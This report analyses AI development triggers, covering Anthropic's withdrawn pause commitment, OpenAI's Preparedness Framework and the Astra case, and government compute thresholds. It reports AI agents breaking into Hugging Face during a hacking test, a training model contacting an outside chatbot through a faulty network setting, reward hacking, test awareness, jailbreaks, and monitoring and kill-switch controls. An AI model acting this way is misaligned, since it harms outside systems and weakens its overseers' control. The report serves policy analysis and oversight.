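On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining losses of successive Claude models and argued that a limit on loss alone would not contain the risk. His main objection was that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models he compared differed even more:

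| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar problem with regulation that assumes more advanced AI will come from larger-scale pretraining. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, so a limit on training compute could also miss capable models.

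Citing Goodhart's law, Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. A limit on pretraining might lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what its developer intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models got larger, which would be a reason not to discourage larger models. Kaplan cautioned that the models' growing awareness of tests complicated this comparison.

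He preferred that developers combine several measures. They would benchmark the finished model, for example with the Epoch index, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also bring in resident outside auditors and wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. The combination covers advances that pretraining loss misses, but some of the signals have problems. The models at the top of the Epoch index did not meet Epoch's standard for real work, and METR could not publish most of its evidence on research speed.

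One advantage of pretraining loss over these tests is that a developer knows it before the later stages of training begin. It could therefore serve as an early warning, with a low loss requiring the developer to prepare security and test more often, while test results from the finished model would determine whether work must stop. In Kaplan's comparison, the loss would have given advance notice of GPT-4.5, but only a test after reinforcement learning would have caught o3. Requiring a review when either measure crosses its threshold would catch both models but produce more false alarms.

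None of the proposals is yet a usable trigger. Pachocki named a range in which he expects new abilities but set no first limit or start date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also left open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it. Constantin found that Altman and Brockman also set no first limit in their post and didn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In IT之家's account, Kaplan's alternative has no numerical thresholds or enforcer either. His resident auditors might see a dangerous result before anyone else outside the company, but someone would still have to give them the power to stop the work.

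## Case reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both published triggers in 2023. By December 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, OpenAI was rewriting its rules, and both companies had slowed some of their work. Their cases are the most direct evidence of what happens when a model approaches a threshold its developer wrote, though most of this evidence comes from the developers themselves.

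### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. The policy paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The company described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

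The escape clause was in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

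The second wording is much weaker, because competitors with similar models and poorer security are far more common than reckless actors on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's promise to pause therefore depended on its rivals well before the company withdrew it.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution against biological risk. They include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), limits on access, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic believed that it met the ASL-3 standard, so the rule did not require a pause. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

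If the risk was low all along, Anthropic overreacted, but the precaution only took engineering time and blocked some requests from legitimate customers. A modest probability of danger justifies a precaution of that size. The next level would have required much more.

### What the rule changed inside the company

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, and the next month he began pushing to replace it. When version 3.0 came out, he published an account of the old policy's effects. Because he led the rewriting, he had reason to stress the old policy's faults, which makes the successes he reported more credible.

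The clearest success was in resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something like the policy. Much of the difficulty was organizational. Researchers had to build the classifiers, and product teams had to run them without slowing the service. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and companies that sold Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to adopt the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities. The policy gave them a common goal, and one official was responsible for following it through.

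This fits the theory of time inconsistency, which predicts that people build a safeguard early if they believe the company will insist on it. But Karnofsky thinks the main motivation was the prospect of embarrassment, since everyone knew the leadership had publicly committed to the goal. If he is right, a trigger may not need a drastic penalty to get safeguards built. He was also unsure whether this particular goal deserved all the effort it received.

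The effects on security were mixed. Anthropic limited how much data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal model weights because the files are very large. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that concentrating on the weights took effort away from dull, general security work that protects against many kinds of attack. Even when a trigger has a clear threshold, people can disagree about the action it requires. Some Anthropic staff thought ASL-3 required stopping a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind.

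Staff generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers once models crossed the thresholds above ASL-3. The leadership saw a reasonable chance that this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or cutting it back so far that the effect would be similar.

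Everyone involved knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, though as an insider he is poorly placed to judge.

His account complicates the earlier worked example, in which pressure distorted a judge's decision but did not affect the trigger. At Anthropic the trigger itself created pressure, because a person still had to declare the threshold crossed. A stricter required action can therefore give less protection if it makes that declaration less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would declare that a dangerous model had crossed the threshold 90 percent of the time if the rule required moderate safeguards that removed half the risk.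 It would do so only 40 percent of the time if the rule required a pause of several years that removed all the risk. The moderate rule would remove 45 percent of the risk overall and the strict one 40 percent.

Karnofsky concluded that a company should set ambitious but achievable targets. This would relieve the pressure, but the safeguards a company can achieve may not be enough to make its model safe.

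### What replaced the pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund set out the conditions that took its place:

- **Whatever rivals do,** Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model could sabotage the systems it works on with very serious results, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. If a model reaches the threshold for automated research, Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals in a published plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.
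- **If other companies adopt stronger safeguards, or if Anthropic has a clear lead,** it will adopt stronger ones too.
- **If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better,** it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the costs are comparable.

Everything else became a recommendation to the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights.

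Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs. If everyone knew what rivals were doing, the two policies might often lead to the same safeguards. But Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard to know how well competitors control their risks. Without that evidence, Anthropic would by default keep the strict safeguards under the old policy and go without them under the new one.

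Anthropic also dropped a threshold that models would have reached sooner. Under it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The only research threshold now is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

In return, the company promised more disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, including on unreleased models if they pose significantly more risk than public ones. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other developers' models already pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if Anthropic has removed significant parts of it and the model could automate or dramatically speed up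 the work of top research teams in sensitive fields.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people had understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. Some critics now doubt the company will keep its new commitments either. One reader of Karnofsky's account had expected Anthropic to break its promise and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to disclaim responsibility for the lack of regulation.

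Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that critics should judge each change on its merits. He argued that if Anthropic paused alone, it would probably look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. If those rivals prefer racing even to a joint pause, the conditional promises described earlier wouldn't persuade them.

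Williams and Freund came around to a similar view. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either obey it and fall behind or use the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk. They preferred an honest withdrawal, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

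Anthropic did not break the literal terms of its policy, because the policy contained an escape clause. But the clause was in a footnote, which does little for staff, customers and officials who relied on the main promise. Commitments are useful mainly because other people can plan around them. Anthropic withdrew this one when it expected to face the harder thresholds within two years, which is when advocates of rules say discretion becomes tempting.

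Another argument for rules is that triggers written in 2020 would already have fired. Someone writing a trigger then might well have set it to fire when a model could find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser, or when one broke into another company's systems without being told to. Both had happened by September 2026. On this view, people get used to each new ability, so those who decide case by case keep going past the point where they would once have said they would stop.

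But a person in 2020 might equally have chosen an ability that turned out to be fairly harmless, such as passing a medical exam, and a trigger based on that would have caused an overreaction. If an old trigger would have fired, that could mean either that developers have since become complacent or that they have learned something. An institution could make it easier to tell which by recording the new evidence about harm that led it to move a threshold.

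### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment (making models act as people intend) and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

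The conditions that replaced the pause did not require this delay. It came less than four weeks after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At least one METR researcher took this to mean that Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. Under version 3.0, crossing that threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing its Roadmap goals, but not to stopping. According to Karnofsky, declaring the equivalent threshold crossed under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown.

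Still, the old rule might not have produced a much longer stop. Anthropic might have used the escape clause, or decided that METR's comparison, which started in 2024, didn't match the company's own definition. The leadership may also have found a six-week delay easier to choose because it did not commit them to a pause of unknown length.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November update suggested, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks. The delay matters commercially, but it only briefly postpones the next model's capabilities.

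Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait of its own. Such a rule avoids the problem Karnofsky described, because nobody has to declare a model dangerous before the wait applies. But someone may still have to decide which models are capable enough to count, and 14 days is too short for the kind of human trial described in the previous section.

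Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable. But he wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to what Anthropic used to promise on its own. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if a company blames its rivals for its weaker commitments, it should campaign harder for regulation.

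### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to build, without human help, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers) for many well-defended critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

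OpenAI's requirement to "halt further development" until it has specified Critical-level safeguards also applies to its Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. Once it has specified them, the company must have adequate safeguards in place during development as well as before release.

Two other provisions apply earlier. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before any formal decision. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must add protection during development. These provisions work like Karnofsky's buffer, but OpenAI decides how much protection is enough and which work must wait for it.

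### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and announced this the next day. Besides the partial pause described earlier, it extended its monitoring to cover risky actions in all of Astra's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown.

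The framework supports extra protection for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical. But it requires a halt only once a model has reached the threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI had not decided that Astra had reached it. The company therefore chose how far to slow down. If it had treated "cannot rule out" as "has reached", it would have had to halt all development until it had written the missing standards. Instead, some training and evaluation continued. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still paused, and that it was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

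OpenAI's delay of its Astra model tests a prediction by Karnofsky, who did not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls Astra possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. The delay refutes Karnofsky only if a partial slowdown of a few weeks counts as significant.

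On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in a browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

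These published examples are impressive but fall some way short of the framework's literal wording, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. OpenAI appears to have used judgment to declare the threshold met earlier than a strict reader might have, whereas one would expect a company under commercial pressure to err by declaring it too late.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it began releasing the model within days. The public therefore learned at the same time that the rule applied and that the company had satisfied it. The early warning may have worked as intended, giving OpenAI time to build the safeguards before it made a formal decision. Or the company may have put off the formal decision until it was ready to satisfy the rule. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which happened by publishing the date and reasoning of its Safety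 Advisory Group's decision.

The safeguards had to stop attackers from using Astra and stop Astra from acting without permission. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%). OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitoring, and at launch it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

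To check for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but not conclusive. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, for example, Astra's true rate of attempted attacks could still be as high as about 3 percent. Astra might also have recognized that it was being tested.

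The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but leaves the company to decide what results are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Astra supports this objection, because OpenAI decided what would satisfy the rule while it had a model waiting for release.

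### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

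The framework did not require any of these pauses. In it, OpenAI had warned that a model able to get around restrictions on its activity could undermine the company's control of every other risk, but had not committed to stopping if this happened. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are adequate, but the company went much further than that. The incident doesn't account for all of the delay, because OpenAI also cited the early findings about Astra as a reason for slowing down.

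Case-by-case judgment probably led to a quick response here because the evidence was unambiguous. Agents had entered another company's systems, which is much harder to explain away than a high test score. But an institution that waits for such evidence acts only after someone has suffered harm.

The incident also showed a weakness in OpenAI's earlier judgment. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the break-in happened during an evaluation. Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that this added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

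### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new monitoring came with the 30-minute rule, described earlier, for serious alarms. A real incident tested it on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to contact an outside chatbot. If the rule covered this alarm, the company stopped the job about two hours late.

OpenAI was late in taking the small action it had promised, but then chose to do far more than the rule required. Although the rule covered only the affected activity, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

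The company later described the pause as commercially costly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the pause as a safety decision made without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards because of a rival only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. So if OpenAI doesn't know what competitors are doing, its safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 makes the stronger safeguards optional in that situation.

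In the autumn, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. A written rule may have required the delay, because the framework forbids releasing a highly capable model until its safeguards are sufficient. But someone at OpenAI had to judge that the safeguards were insufficient. Outsiders don't know which standard the model failed, so they can't tell whether the rule left the company any choice.

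### Rewriting the rules while using them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described itself as a "living document". The company revised it in April 2025 and in May 2026 still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were reaching thresholds that the document had mostly treated as hypothetical. OpenAI said that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

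The new approach relies more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case as something to work towards, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that are hard to predict.

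A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail, whereas a safety case would have required managers to show that it would work in the cold. This approach can still fail if the same people write the argument and judge whether it is convincing.

By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public use. Training took place without live internet access. The company's Safety Advisory Group might review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. A model now has to pass a review even if no test has shown it to be dangerous. The rule sets when the review happens, and people still decide whether the model can move forward.

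At lower levels, OpenAI made more of its response automatic. According to The Insider, every research job has an identifier in the Control Room system, and the software that runs the model must obtain permission before it produces an answer. Once staff or the monitor stop a job, it loses permission within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs lose permission until it works again. Otherwise, an attacker or a model trying to escape control would have a reason to disable the system. A software fault can therefore stop harmless research, but staff can easily restart it.

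### Which actions a written rule required

| Event | Prior trigger | Required action | Action taken | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Biological capability threshold | ASL-3 safeguards | Activated them as a precaution | No pause required |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 | Evidence that safeguards are not working | Check the evidence and review the safeguards | Stopped risky research jobs, paused some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
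| Astra, 7 August | Forecast of Critical ability | Extra safeguards during development | Paused work below the new security standard | Varied, with 25 days until clearance for release |
| Astra, 1 September | Critical threshold | Halt until standards exist, then adequate safeguards | Declared the threshold met and the safeguards sufficient together | None announced after the declaration |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Serious alarm not shown to be false within 30 minutes | Pause the activity | Stopped the job late, then all training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
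| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn | Safeguards judged insufficient for release | Don't release | Held the model back | Open-ended in November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | None | None | Postponed pretraining | At least six weeks |

No rule required the longest stops with a known length, which contradicts the view that companies slow down only when a rule forces them to. This doesn't show that discretion is generally stricter than rules, because all of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident or a clear warning, and both companies were under unusual public pressure in late 2026.

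The rules seem to have mattered more for preparation. Anthropic had classifiers ready in 2025 because its policy had required them for years, and OpenAI had a definition of Critical ability that it could apply to Astra within days of the first results.

### Companies reporting on themselves

Nobody can calculate from these seven events how often the companies dismiss real dangers, because the cases that would reveal dismissal are the most likely to be missing. A company announces a pause, but it has little reason to announce that it looked at a worrying result and carried on.

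The length of a delay is also hard to check. Amodei gave both the original and the new date for Anthropic's pretraining, but the public had no earlier schedule to compare them with. Companies may also benefit from appearing careful. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of his announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The rise may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

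Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. However, a third party reviews each year whether the company followed its main procedures, and many employees can read the full Risk Reports. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Misleading outsiders is riskier for a company when employees can compare the internal and public versions and feel able to speak up.

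OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organizations deeper access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will also see records of flagged behavior and of OpenAI's interventions, which could begin to show which warnings did not lead to a pause.

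ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the state may be counting minor events that OpenAI would not describe as a loss of control. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that outside evaluators' agreements may not let them see.

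## Government responses: thresholds in law and case-by-case decisions

Governments can impose triggers on companies that would not adopt them voluntarily. The main laws so far base their triggers on the amount of computation used to train a model, because a developer can estimate this before running any safety tests.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. These duties began in August 2025,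 and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for neglecting them.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, but they didn't have to delay a model, whatever the results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

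California's SB 53 also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that has trained a model above it and earns more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach. New York's legislature first voted to ban deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban.

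| Rule | Training threshold | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ | Report on training, security and test results | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
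| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours |

The EU's threshold triggers duties that legislators chose, while the state laws make companies keep promises they wrote themselves. None of the state laws sets a level of ability at which work must stop. There is a reasonable case for this approach. The newsletter Transformer argued that companies under competitive pressure will ignore voluntary promises, but that too little is known about dangerous abilities to put specific if-then commitments into law. It also warned that legislators who wait for a model to cross a threshold may need another 24 months to pass a law.

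SB 53's weakness is that a company can promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did not prohibit this.

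Training computation is also a rough proxy for danger, and by Kaplan's account most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶. The EU's lower threshold will cover more models, both capable and harmless. Since crossing it mostly leads to testing and paperwork, including a harmless model by mistake does far less harm than halting one by mistake would.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

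R1 would not have reached any of these thresholds. A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of text. The model underneath R1 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The training compute for R1's base model was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The further training that produced R1 added little.

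The first official actions relied on rules written for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January, eight days after R1's release, and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app later that month. These decisions were about personal data and national security, and had little to do with what R1 could help its users do.

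Some people thought governments were doing too little. Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports. He said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether a model would give out dangerous biological information, though he did not think the model was dangerous yet. Others worried that governments would overreact. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned AI trade with China, and critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek a crime.

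R1 was mainly a surprise about cost and Chinese competition, so a trigger based on surprise alone would have caused an overreaction. Its lack of safeguards was a better reason for concern, but the US government took eight months to publish its own tests. In those tests, a later version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

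### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It limited access to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to warn them about it. No law required the meeting or the limits on access. The European Commission's power to fine developers would not take effect for another four months.

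The warning was a quick first response that took few resources and reached people who could repair their own systems, but it put no limit on the next developer with a similar model. Some researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, while Anthropic wanted the government to do more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model or pull it from the market. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

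### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, two days after the Axios report and shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

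The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone, although the government had ordered only a partial suspension.

The legal ground was national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

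Anthropic considered this an overreaction. It argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing, and that defenders used this ability every day (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The company said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the jailbreak, and officials may have known about a more serious problem that they did not disclose. Outsiders can't judge this without the government's evidence.

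A trigger written before the launch could have narrowed the dispute. It might have required the developer to fix a limited jailbreak within a week and to suspend the model only if someone found a universal one. Officials would then have had to say which kind they had found.

The restriction was temporary. In July, Representative Ted Lieu complained that Commerce had "awkwardly" fallen back on an export law because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report on his bill. He was objecting to the lack of a proper legal tool, regardless of whether the suspension was justified.

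### The agent intrusions

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. California's reporting rule was already in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody may fall outside the definition.

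Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, a week after the disclosure. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to suspend or shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would subject developers to audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Fable 5 jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, would not have met that high standard.

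Neither bill had passed by December. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only one working week left before the November elections. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) thought a consensus on federal rules that year was almost unimaginable.

The administration's main response came on 29 September, 75 days after the disclosure, when Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The White House had also just agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps one government warn another only if the company involved has first told its own government.

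OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The reporting deadlines in the table would not necessarily have made it faster. Reports go to a California office under California's rule and to European authorities under the EU's, and will go to a New York office under New York's. None of these rules guarantees a prompt warning to a foreign agency whose system an AI agent has accessed, although that agency is the one that can check its records and fix the vulnerability.

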